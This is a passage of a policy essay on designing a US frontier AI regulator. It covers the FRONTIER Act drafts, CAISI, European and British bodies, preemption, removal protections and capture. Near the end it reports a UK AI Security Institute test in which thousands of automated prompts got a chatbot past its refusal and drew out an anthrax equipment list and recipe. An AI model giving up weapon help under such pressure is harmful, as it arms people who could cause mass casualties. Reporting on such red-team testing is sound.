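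The House Science Committee voted on 25 June 2026 to advance a bill that would write the centre into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill would rename it again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and give the Secretary of Commerce 60 days to establish it within NIST (House Science Committee, 2026).

Some supporters of private evaluators think giving CAISI more money to run tests would achieve little. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that the necessary tests don't exist yet, and that licensing private evaluators would attract money and talent to invent them. This is a good argument against relying on a single official test, but a weaker one against giving CAISI powers, because somebody in government still has to judge whether a private evaluator's methods are any good, and CAISI's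 staff are the most likely to know.

A more serious worry is that developers, who now let CAISI test their models voluntarily, may show less to testers who can also punish them. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and makes recommendations, while the Federal Aviation Administration writes and enforces the rules. Congress could similarly keep CAISI as the tester and let a separate regulator compel developers to give CAISI access.

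Security agencies know more than civilian testers about foreign hackers and weapons programmes, and they already have a part in AI policy. According to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), the June 2026 executive order that set up the agency reviews of new models also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity, based on voluntary collaboration. The Treasury was to consult the national cyber director, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA would issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including frontier models. Nearly all of this concerns defending computers.

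These agencies would be a poor choice to run the whole system. Much of their work is secret, so courts and the public would struggle to tell whether they had treated a developer fairly. They also want powerful models for their own operations, which could make them slow to restrict a useful one. Requiring the regulator to consult them about cyber and weapons tests would provide most of the benefit of their involvement.

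The Food and Drug Administration can judge an AI diagnostic tool and the highway safety agency can judge a driverless car, but neither of these sector regulators has any reason to look at a general-purpose model during training. If each sector regulator demanded its own tests of the same model, developers would repeat a lot of work and nobody would yet be responsible for catastrophic risk.

### One American proposal in three drafts

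The proposal from Obernolte and Trahan has had three administering bodies since June 2026. The June discussion draft, called the Great American AI Act, gave the work to CAISI. According to the summary from Trahan's office, a director chosen by the Secretary of Commerce would have licensed outside evaluators, received incident reports and continued to publish voluntary guidelines. The draft included an annual budget and special hiring powers.

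The July bill, the FRONTIER Act, does not mention CAISI. It assigns the work to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It creates that post in a single line of its definitions, which otherwise provides only that the Secretary of Commerce appoints the Under Secretary. No other section sets up an office or authorises money for one.

The workload would still be heavy. The 180-day deadline for the minimum framework requirements also applies to rules for licensing and overseeing outside evaluators, and to criteria for deciding which changes to a model or framework count as significant. All of these would have to go through public notice and comment. A 2022 law gave CISA two years just to propose a rule on reporting cyber incidents, and CISA, a large existing agency, needed all of that time. An official who starts without a staff will probably miss the deadline or meet it with rules that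 lack detail.

In an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model without the Under Secretary's agreement, but would have to consult them first.

The switch away from CAISI may have had more to do with congressional committees than with design. The House Science Committee oversees NIST and was advancing its own bill on CAISI. LegiScan shows that the FRONTIER Act went mainly to Energy and Commerce, with Science as a second committee, and the sponsors describe the bill in a press release on Capitol Releases as the "Commerce-focused portions" of the June draft. If Congress passed both bills as they stand, the Commerce Department's regulator would have no testers. They would work at CAISI, which would have no powers and would report to a different under secretary, and neither body would have to work with the other.

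Trahan's revision of 19 November would create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department. An office is easier to fund and staff than a title, but much of its effectiveness would depend on whether it could use CAISI's testers. The rival SAFE AI Act returns to the June approach and gives CAISI itself powers over developers. Its sponsors were still seeking comments when they published their outline, and Beyer said in Rep. Sara Jacobs's announcement that they were coordinating with the committees of jurisdiction.

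For the next few years, the most practical choice is probably an office in the Commerce Department with a written duty to use CAISI for testing. It could open sooner than a commission, and it would keep the people who test models separate from the people who punish developers. Congress could set a date for deciding whether to turn the office into a commission. If it did become one, the commission would inherit a trained staff, as the NRC did.

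### Bodies that already exist in Europe, Britain and the states

The European Union gave the job to its existing executive, the European Commission, which set up the AI Office in early 2024 inside its department for digital policy. The AI Act gives the Commission sole power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through outside experts. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and since August 2026 it has been able to impose fines. National authorities supervise most of the products that other companies build on these models.

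A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts advises the AI Office. The panel can issue a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the Union, or belongs in the systemic-risk category but has not been placed there. An alert allows the Commission to use its powers but does not require it to. The expert panels in the July text of the FRONTIER Act would be much weaker, because they would advise only on granting and revoking evaluators' licences. An American regulator would benefit from a panel that could issue alerts about models on its own initiative.

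However, the AI Office is not an independent agency. The commissioners who make the formal decisions also negotiate trade with the United States, so a tariff dispute could easily affect how they treat an American developer.

Britain has no regulator for frontier AI, but the AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests frontier models and studies safeguards. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. The institute has no statutory power over developers, so it needs their agreement to get access to models. It can warn ministers that a model is dangerous but cannot make the developer act.

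New York's RAISE Act, as amended, creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks, insurers and cryptocurrency companies. Once the law takes effect, large developers will have to file disclosure statements and report incidents to the office, which will publish an annual report. The state attorney general will take violators to court. California has no specialist office. Its developers report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which is staffed around the clock but has little experience with AI models. The state's attorney general enforces the law.

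Of these bodies, only the AI Office can both examine a frontier model and act on what it finds. The New York and California offices mostly collect information, and they have no obvious way to check a developer's claims about biological weapons against classified evidence. But California's system is already running, and no federal office has one running yet.

### The case for no new regulator

Opponents of a new agency can argue that the country already has enough tools. The newest is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, which President Trump signed with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and with Greg Brockman of OpenAI. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.

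Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the accord's four layers of control. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats and to unintended hacking. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks the controls again. An independent board committee receives reports from all of them and oversees the fixes.

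Five days later Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a senior Pentagon technology official and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. They report to the president and the White House chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

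On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on the dates listed in CNA (2026). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will put the internal controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the same day.

Speed is the best argument for this approach. If the companies keep to the dates, they will have auditors about three months after signing. The FRONTIER Act would give large developers a year from enactment to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor, and nobody knows when it might be enacted. Companies can also revise a voluntary standard whenever the technology changes, and the accord commits them to meet regularly for that purpose.

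Existing law fills some of the remaining gaps. Kupor has pointed to product liability and corporate responsibility laws as ways to hold developers accountable, according to MeriTalk. Product liability law lets people injured by a defective product sue its maker, even if no official foresaw the defect. The accord may also have some indirect legal force, because the FTC, whose chairman helps lead the task force, can act against companies that deceive the public. For example, it might pursue a developer that publicly promised an outside audit and then skipped it.

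But the accord leaves the companies to supervise themselves. It creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord has no government-appointed auditor or common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose its own auditor and tests. Auditors report to the board, which need not publish their findings. Amazon and Microsoft, which also train large models, did not sign.

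Liability works best for moderate accidents. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can pay for $1 billion of damage and has good reason to avoid it. It could not compensate for a pandemic, and a small developer could not pay even the $1 billion. Victims would also have to prove that the model contributed to an attack, using records that the developer holds. Liability is worth keeping alongside regulation, but it cannot stop a release that officials already know is dangerous.

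The administration has also accepted part of the case for a regulator. Kupor said that the government would not "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work", and MeriTalk reports that the task force is considering how officials could verify safety claims independently. The accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

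The present system is not wholly voluntary either. Like Hashim and colleagues, ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* describes informal control over releases, with the administration regularly blocking them on unspecified criteria. The FRONTIER Act would give developers some protection by making the Secretary of Commerce's emergency orders the only way anyone in the federal government, including the president, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But officials could still cite other reasons for restricting a model.

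The accord is a reasonable stopgap while Congress works on the bills. Its four layers would fit into most of them without much change, and the companies' first audits will give some evidence of whether the layers work.

### Dividing authority between Washington and the states

A valid federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it. Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all (full preemption), or it can set a minimum and allow stricter state laws (floor preemption), as the federal law on medical privacy does.

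Attempts to broadly preempt state AI laws have mostly failed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast. An executive order in December 2025 then directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" ones from part of a federal broadband fund. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

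The draft Great American AI Act would have preempted, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. States could still have regulated how people use AI. Besides the frontier safety laws, the draft would have overridden a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, according to Roll Call. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. Seven weeks later, the sponsors had narrowed the preemption clause to three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Bullock then called the revised bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he still wanted some flaws fixed.

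The argument for full preemption is stronger for frontier models than for most products. A developer trains one model for the whole country, so a California rule in effect governs Texans, who had no vote on it. Fifty sets of audits would waste the time of a small pool of experts. The tech trade group CCIA estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. It counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law.

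Those figures are weak evidence about frontier safety laws. About $561 billion of the estimated saving is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and Broadband Breakfast notes that this amount depends on CCIA's own assumptions. The calculation also covers state AI laws in general, most of which the FRONTIER Act would leave in place. Only three states have frontier safety statutes, and the California and New York laws use the same thresholds for large developers. The patchwork is small so far, though more states could add to it.

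The July clause is also ambiguous. It bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations". On one reading, "new" exempts laws already in force before the federal one. Yet the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets. Courts would have to decide whether the clause covers those laws, and developers could meanwhile claim that they were no longer bound by them.

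The clause protects anyone who builds or owns an AI model of any size, including companies that the federal duties don't cover. No state could therefore make Cedar, the invented developer below the FRONTIER Act's threshold, report on catastrophic risk.

Floor preemption, which Trahan's revision adopts, would probably solve both problems. Jacobs likewise calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy says it leaves room for Utah to set its own safeguards. The main difficulty with floor preemption is deciding which state laws are stricter. For example, a state law requiring developers to publish more detail about their security would make them more open but might also help thieves. The statute could let the federal office issue an opinion on such a law and leave the final decision to the courts.

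Timing may matter as much as scope. Under the July bill, preemption would begin on enactment and have no end date. If a new Congress passed the same text and the president signed it on 1 March 2027, the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws would lose their force that day, provided the clause works as the sponsors intend. The Under Secretary's regulations would be due on 28 August 2027, and existing large developers would not need a federal safety framework or an auditor until 1 March 2028. For up to a year, no American law would require the largest AI companies to follow a safety framework. If the new office started slowly, there could be no minimum federal standards for the first frameworks.

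Floor preemption narrows this gap only if its wording protects state duties that have no federal equivalent in force yet. A safer clause would displace state law on each subject only once the matching federal duty took effect, and would restore it if a court struck the federal rule down. Developers that want a single rulebook would then have a reason to help the federal office finish its rules on time.

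## Protecting the regulator from political and industry pressure

A Commerce Department office could open quickly, but the secretary who chose its head could press that person to go easy on a developer. Lawmakers often respond to this concern by calling a regulator independent without saying from whom. A frontier AI regulator needs some independence from ministers (in the United States, the president and cabinet secretaries), developers and security agencies.

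### Independence from whom

Ministers may want the regulator to spare a company that supports the stock market, or to punish one that has criticised them. Developers hold most of the technical information and can offer officials much better-paid jobs. Security agencies control classified evidence that the regulator needs to judge weapons risks.

A safeguard against pressure from one group can give another group more influence. If Congress funds the regulator entirely from fees, officials no longer have to please the politicians who write the budget, but they may hesitate to upset the companies that pay the fees, especially as only about five would fall into the FRONTIER Act's top tier. A long ban on taking industry jobs after leaving the regulator reduces developers' influence over officials, but it also deters recruits, and an office short of experts will have to borrow them from intelligence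 agencies or from the developers themselves. Preventing ministers from dismissing the regulator's head also protects a head who has become too friendly with the industry.

David Sacks is more worried about ministers. He is a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI adviser until March 2026 and now co-chairs the president's science and technology council. On a podcast in November he predicted that Democrats would create a federal AI department and refuse to approve models until developers had dealt with "disinformation", according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). The FRONTIER Act gives officials little scope to do that, because it defines catastrophic risk as a closed list of dangers such as help with weapons. Officials would have much more scope under a bill that told them to prevent "harm" in general.

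### What Trump v. Slaughter decided

For decades, Congress protected the heads of independent commissions by letting presidents dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office" or similar grounds. The Supreme Court upheld that rule for the Federal Trade Commission in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners without citing any of those grounds, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

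On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that the president could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which had allowed Congress to protect FTC commissioners from such dismissals. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must be able to dismiss at will anyone who uses that power. It counted three of the FTC's activities as executive: writing binding rules, deciding cases against companies and suing for penalties. An AI regulator would almost certainly do at least one of these, so a clause protecting its head from dismissal would probably fail in court. Abdul El-Sayed, Michigan's senator-elect, campaigned for an AI safety agency that would be both "Cabinet-Level" and "Independent". Congress could still create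 a Cabinet-level agency, but the president could fire its head for any reason.

The decision leaves a few openings for protecting officials from removal. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld removal protection for Federal Reserve governors because of the central bank's distinct history, according to Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes that ruling as narrow and about the governor not getting a chance to argue her case. A new AI agency can't claim a history like the Federal Reserve's, which goes back to the country's first national banks.

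A more promising option is to protect a body that only gathers and reports information. The Court acknowledged that some offices hold no executive power, and contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature" that help Congress legislate. Congress could perhaps protect the head of a testing institute that published its findings and left another body to issue any orders. The institute might have to sit outside the executive branch, as Congress's audit office does, and it probably couldn't punish a developer for refusing access. No court has yet ruled on this arrangement for AI.

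The Court also left open whether Congress can restrict the removal of "inferior officers", who answer to another appointee instead of directly to the president. The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary would probably be one. But earlier cases allowed removal protection only for those with limited duties and no policymaking role, and the Under Secretary would write national rules.

The ruling also makes it riskier to give a regulator broad powers and plan to reduce them later. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, observed that a president would probably veto any bill that cut these agencies' powers, so Congress might need a two-thirds majority to take those powers back.

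### Choosing and keeping the head

Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce alone appoints the Under Secretary. The department's other under secretaries need a presidential nomination and Senate confirmation. Confirmation lets senators question a nominee in public about shareholdings, past employers and promises made to the White House. It matters more since *Slaughter*, because Congress can no longer protect an official from dismissal, but the Senate can still reject a nominee. Confirmation can also cause delays, which held back the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in its first year. Congress could limit the harm by letting a career deputy use all the office's powers until the Senate votes.

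A fixed term now protects its holder much less than it used to. Christopher Hanson's term on the nuclear regulator, the NRC, ran until 2029, but in June 2025 an email ended it immediately without giving a reason, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). The White House said that organisations work better when "leaders are rowing in the same direction". Hanson said the president had fired him without cause, but he did not challenge the removal, so no court ruled on it. A term that outlasts one presidency still helps somewhat, because a new president has to make a visible decision to end it early.

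Congress could also require the president to explain a dismissal. It already requires 30 days' notice and written reasons before a president removes an inspector general, who audits an agency from within. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025 without that notice, so such a rule offers weak protection.

A commission's main remaining advantage is its voting rules. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a bare majority to act. If a five-member commission needed four votes, the three members from the president's party would have to persuade at least one of the other two. But a president could fire those two, leaving the commission unable to act. It would be safer to require four votes only for decisions that loosen safeguards, such as exempting a developer or lifting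 an emergency order. Firing the minority would then leave existing safeguards in place, and the chair could still act alone in an emergency.

### Money and later jobs

Fees give a regulator less independence from politicians than they seem to. The NRC recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates, but Congress still decides each year how much it may spend. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024, but Congress cut the limit on that money by almost half the next year.

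Fees can also give companies a say in how a regulator works. The Food and Drug Administration renegotiates its drug-review fees with the industry every five years, and the talks include targets for how fast it reviews drugs. For AI, the best arrangement is probably a levy set by a formula in the statute, based for example on a developer's spending on computation. The levy should not depend on whether the regulator approves a model, and Congress should appropriate the money for several years at a time. The July text of the FRONTIER Act does none of this, and gives the Under Secretary only a narrow power to charge fees.

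Federal criminal law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, but agencies can grant waivers. An AI regulator will want to hire people who own shares or options in their former employers, so its statute should say when they must sell and require the agency to publish every waiver.

The general federal rules on later employment mostly restrict former officials from lobbying their old agency. They don't stop an official from joining a developer immediately after supervising it. Bank supervision has a stricter rule that would suit AI: the senior examiner of a large bank generally cannot take pay from that bank for a year after leaving government. A similar rule would address the most important temptation, which is to go easy on a prospective employer, and still let engineers join companies they had never supervised. The licensed outside evaluators will need their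 own conflict-of-interest rules.

### Reasons, courts and auditors

Pressure is easier to resist when officials must explain their decisions in writing. A secretary who wants to override the office's experts should have to publish their advice and the reasons for rejecting it. Secrecy for national security can defeat this safeguard. Anthropic, for example, said that a Commerce Department directive in June 2026 gave it about 90 minutes' warning and no specifics, Freedom Bunker reports. When officials need to keep some reasons secret, the law could require them to give their full explanation to a judge and to the congressional intelligence committees.

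Courts can make a regulator follow its statute even when the president wants something else. Jud Mathews, a law professor, argues in *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) that courts are now better able to do this because, since a 2024 ruling, judges have interpreted statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading. He also warns that judges usually review a decision after it has been made and have no special skill in weighing technical risks.

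Courts offer little protection when a regulator captured by industry neglects enforcement, because judges rarely review an agency's choice not to pursue a particular company. Congress can help by writing "shall" instead of "may" in the law and by setting deadlines, since a court can order an agency to do what the law requires. Congress could also have the Comptroller General, who heads its audit office and whom the president cannot fire, check the regulator. This would be a small change to the FRONTIER Act, which would have the same official check the independence of outside evaluators.

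### How developers could capture the regulator

Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about which outcomes would count as capture in American AI policy, which companies were influencing that policy, and how. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others.

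Agenda-setting, or influence over which problems lawmakers discuss at all, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academics in 10 and the management of information in 9. Seven experts mentioned officials' deference to high-status people in the industry, and seven mentioned influence over the media. The study is useful for identifying how industry might influence policy, but it records what a small group of experts believed, so it cannot show how often that influence changed a rule. It also predates every bill now before Congress.

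Companies influence the agenda by publishing their own frameworks for legislation, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in June 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that OpenAI's blueprint limits "safety" to catastrophic risks and leaves out privacy, fraud and discrimination. The institute calls this choice defensible but convenient for the company.

Industry influence through information is probably the hardest kind to prevent. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, says governments often "don't know what questions to ask" about AI (quoted in Chalfant, 2026, *Debatable*). Under OpenAI's blueprint, the government's testers at CAISI would develop their methods with the companies they test. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a body which keeps updating its own standards is constantly open to influence from whoever knows the most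 about the technology. This is a drawback of the flexible rules that Collingridge's argument favours. Public notice and comment reduces the risk because other experts can see a proposed change and object, but this works only if they understand the models well enough.

AI companies can use political spending to influence a regulator through Congress. Chalfant reports that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have begun spending on politics to influence AI rules. A legislator who depends on such money can threaten an agency's budget. Jeff Hauser, who runs the Revolving Door Project, a group that monitors corporate influence on government, told the same outlet that AI companies should be regulated but should not write the rules. Nathan Leamer, whose group is affiliated with a pro-AI political fund, replied that excluding the industry would produce "ignorant policy". Hauser's rule is better suited to making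 decisions than to gathering evidence, because a regulator needs to hear from developers. It can publish what they submit and record every meeting, and its own staff should design at least some of the tests.

### When companies ask for regulation

Sacks makes a different charge, that the companies asking for regulation want to use it against competitors. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with required risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside companies, limits on the speed of recursive self-improvement, and wider control over the pace of AI. Sacks called the plan obvious "regulatory capture". "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," he wrote in a post quoted in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). He added that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

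Sacks is right that fixed costs weigh more heavily on smaller companies. If compliance cost every covered company $20 million a year, that would be 0.2% of the latest yearly revenue of Alder, the invented market leader, and 2.2% of Cedar's, the thrifty rival. It would ruin Elm, the fine-tuning firm, which has $2 million in revenue. Sacks also objected to a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which he put at about a hundredth of the computation behind leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

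But Anthropic's June framework would cover only developers with very large AI revenue or research spending. If the November plan keeps those conditions, Elm and almost all the businesses Sacks describes would owe nothing. VandeHei and Allen reply instead that small models carry risks too, especially when anyone can download and customise them. That is a reason to cover more developers, which would strengthen Sacks's complaint about costs.

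The proposed waiting period before a powerful new model is allowed to help build its successor would hurt the companies with the best models most, because it would slow them and give everyone else time to catch up. It would be an odd request from a company trying to protect its lead, though such a company might accept the wait if its closest rivals had to wait too.

Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) illustrates the charge with the Civil Aeronautics Board, which never approved a new major airline in 40 years. But the board could reject an airline because it thought the market didn't need another. A safety regulator should not have that power, and a bill can explicitly withhold it. The column makes a stronger argument against Amodei's wish for the government to mediate talks between competitors about how fast to develop AI, because companies that agree to slow down together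 may also be agreeing to compete less. To reduce that risk, the regulator could set any limit on the pace of development itself, after public comment, instead of asking the companies to negotiate one.

*David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that in September Sacks asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down. They don't need permission to slow their own work, and Anthropic recently delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks. But a company that slows down can't make its rivals do the same.

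Sacks had earlier accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, replies that licensing need not lead to capture and that plenty of industries thrive under safety rules. This shows that capture is avoidable, but an AI regulator could still be captured.

A company's support for regulation therefore justifies reading its proposal closely, but is a poor reason to reject it. The bill that leaked in October is better evidence of self-interest than anything Amodei has said in favour of regulation, because critics could point to specific clauses that would make it harder to block a dangerous release.

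### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's record

Critics accuse the NRC both of stifling the nuclear industry and of being too close to it. In a 2025 executive order, President Trump faulted the commission for failing to approve commercial reactors in recent decades, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. By then, only two of the reactors whose construction the government had authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia.

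That number overstates the commission's part. American utilities had largely stopped ordering reactors by the late 1970s, as growth in electricity demand slowed and costs rose. The NRC licensed the two Vogtle reactors in 2012, but the first didn't start commercial operation until 2023, mainly because of construction problems. Still, the commission does have an incentive to be cautious, because the public blames a regulator for an accident, while few people notice a safe reactor that nobody built. The commission also charges applicants by the hour for reviewing their designs, so they pay for a slow review.

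The Regulatory Review argues that this caution also led companies to rely on the NRC to decide what was safe, and that many lost the habit and the training to analyse risks themselves. An AI regulator could avoid this by requiring developers to carry out and defend their own assessments, and using official tests to check them.

There is also good evidence for the opposite complaint. In 2001 the NRC's staff suspected cracks in the reactor at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, and wanted an inspection by the end of the year. The commission let the owner keep the plant running until mid-February 2002. Workers then examined the reactor and found that acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football into its steel lid, leaving a lining roughly a centimetre thick to hold back the cooling water. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to limit the owner's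 financial losses.

At the time, NRC commissioners expected to keep their jobs unless the president had cause to remove them. That may have protected them from the White House, but it did not stop the agency from putting a company's costs ahead of an inspection. An internal watchdog with access to the records was needed to show what had gone wrong. Congress also did not have to end the commission's independence to address its caution. In 2024 it passed a law telling the NRC to work more efficiently, and the commission's new mission statement stresses timeliness while keeping its role as a safety regulator that does not promote nuclear power, according to Morgan Lewis' *With a New Chair and Full Commission* (2026).

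Now that presidents can fire commissioners at will, The Regulatory Review predicts more pressure to approve reactors quickly and a higher chance of accidents, though this will take years to test. The American Nuclear Society, which supports nuclear power, said after Hanson's dismissal that arbitrary removals create uncertainty that could delay new reactors, according to E&E News' *Trump firing of NRC commissioner jars agency's leadership*. AI developers might have the same concern about a regulator whose decisions change with each president.

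### A test for a bill's text

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares countries' AI policies by tying every score to a specific provision and recording where evidence is missing. A reader can assess a single bill the same way, by looking for the clause that answers each question below. If the only answer is a promise in a press release, the reader should count the question as unanswered.

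| Question | Weak answer | Stronger answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the head? | One minister alone | The president, with Senate confirmation |
| What happens if the president fires the head? | The office stops work or waits for orders | A named career deputy takes over with full powers |
| Where does the money come from? | Yearly budgets, or fees that companies negotiate | A levy set by formula, available for several years |
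| Can supervisors go straight to a company they supervised? | Yes, if they avoid lobbying | No, for at least a year |
| Who writes the tests? | Developers, or officials working only with them | Officials, after public comment |
| Must officials explain a decision to override experts? | No | Yes, in public or to a judge |
| Can anyone challenge inaction? | No, because every duty is optional | Yes, because the law sets duties and deadlines |
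| Who audits the regulator? | The department that runs it | An auditor who answers to Congress |
| Can the regulator keep out a safe new competitor? | The bill doesn't say | The bill forbids it |

The July text of the FRONTIER Act does badly on the first and third questions, since the Secretary of Commerce alone picks the Under Secretary and the office has no budget. It does better on rule-making, where it requires public comment and sets deadlines. The test covers only a bill's text. Davis-Besse would have been hard to predict from the NRC's statute, so a reader should repeat the test on the regulator's decisions once it has made some.

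## Staffing, funding and technical capacity

Even a well-protected regulator needs staff who can tell a good safety test from a poor one. Such people are scarce, and most work outside government. Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI employ hundreds of researchers on alignment, safety and security, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), while the US government's teams are small and overstretched.

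### The skills a regulator needs

| Skill | What it is for | Where the regulator should get it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning evaluation | Testing what a model can do and checking developers' own results | In-house |
| Biology and chemistry | Judging whether a model's answers would help someone make a weapon | A few specialists in-house, laboratories outside |
| Cybersecurity | Testing a model's hacking ability and checking how a developer protects its weights | In-house, with help from security agencies |
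| Inspection | Visiting developers, interviewing staff and comparing records with practice | In-house |
| Law | Writing rules and orders that survive in court | In-house |
| Economics | Estimating what rules cost and how they affect competition | Mostly outside |
| Incident investigation | Working out from logs and interviews what went wrong | A small team in-house, reserves outside |

A British test shows why a regulator needs staff with different skills. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that in spring 2026, experts at the AI Security Institute asked a chatbot for help making anthrax. It refused until they sent it thousands of automated prompts, then supplied a list of equipment and a step-by-step recipe. Machine learning engineers can get past the safeguard, but a biologist has to judge whether the recipe would work, and a lawyer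 has to decide what a regulator could order the company to do.

The Institute for Law & AI sorts AI security experts into eight groups, including people who attack models and specialists in hardware, forensics and how AI agents interact. It drew up the list for emergencies and included only technical experts. A regulator would also need lawyers to defend its orders in court.

The regulator needs enough machine learning expertise to repeat a sample of the tests it relies on, including those by licensed outside evaluators. A model's score depends partly on the software that testers build around it, as the think tank IFP explains, so a weak set-up can hide a dangerous ability. Testers also have to read hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to see whether it solved a problem by brute force, or failed because the question was faulty. Officials with no experience of this work will struggle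 to notice a contractor's mistakes.

Inspectors, lawyers and the head of any investigation should also be employees, because their decisions can carry legal force. The regulator can buy economic studies and laboratory work, provided somebody on its staff can read the results critically.

### What the existing institutes have

| | CAISI (United States) | AI Security Institute (Britain) | AI Office (European Union) |
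|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Probably about 30 | About 100 | More than 125 in 2025, many on other work |
| Yearly budget | $10 million, or about $15 million with a loan | About $80 million to $90 million | Part of the European Commission's budget |
| Usual pay limit | About $195,000 | £145,000 (about $195,000) | Commission pay scales |
| Access to models | Developers' consent | Developers' consent | Legal right |

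Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI in fiscal 2026, and a two-year loan from a federal technology fund adds about $5 million. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) leaves out the loan and puts the British institute's funding at about eight times CAISI's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* includes the loan and puts British funding at almost six times CAISI's. Both comparisons imply about the same British budget. Transformer also reports that the British institute has more than three times CAISI's staff, which is the basis for the estimate of 30.

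The usual pay limits are almost identical in Britain and the US, so higher pay doesn't explain the British lead. CAISI can pay some senior people more, but the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts the maximum for federal pay at around $250,000, a fraction of what even median AI talent earns in industry. The same salary is probably more attractive in London, where fewer companies compete for these people.

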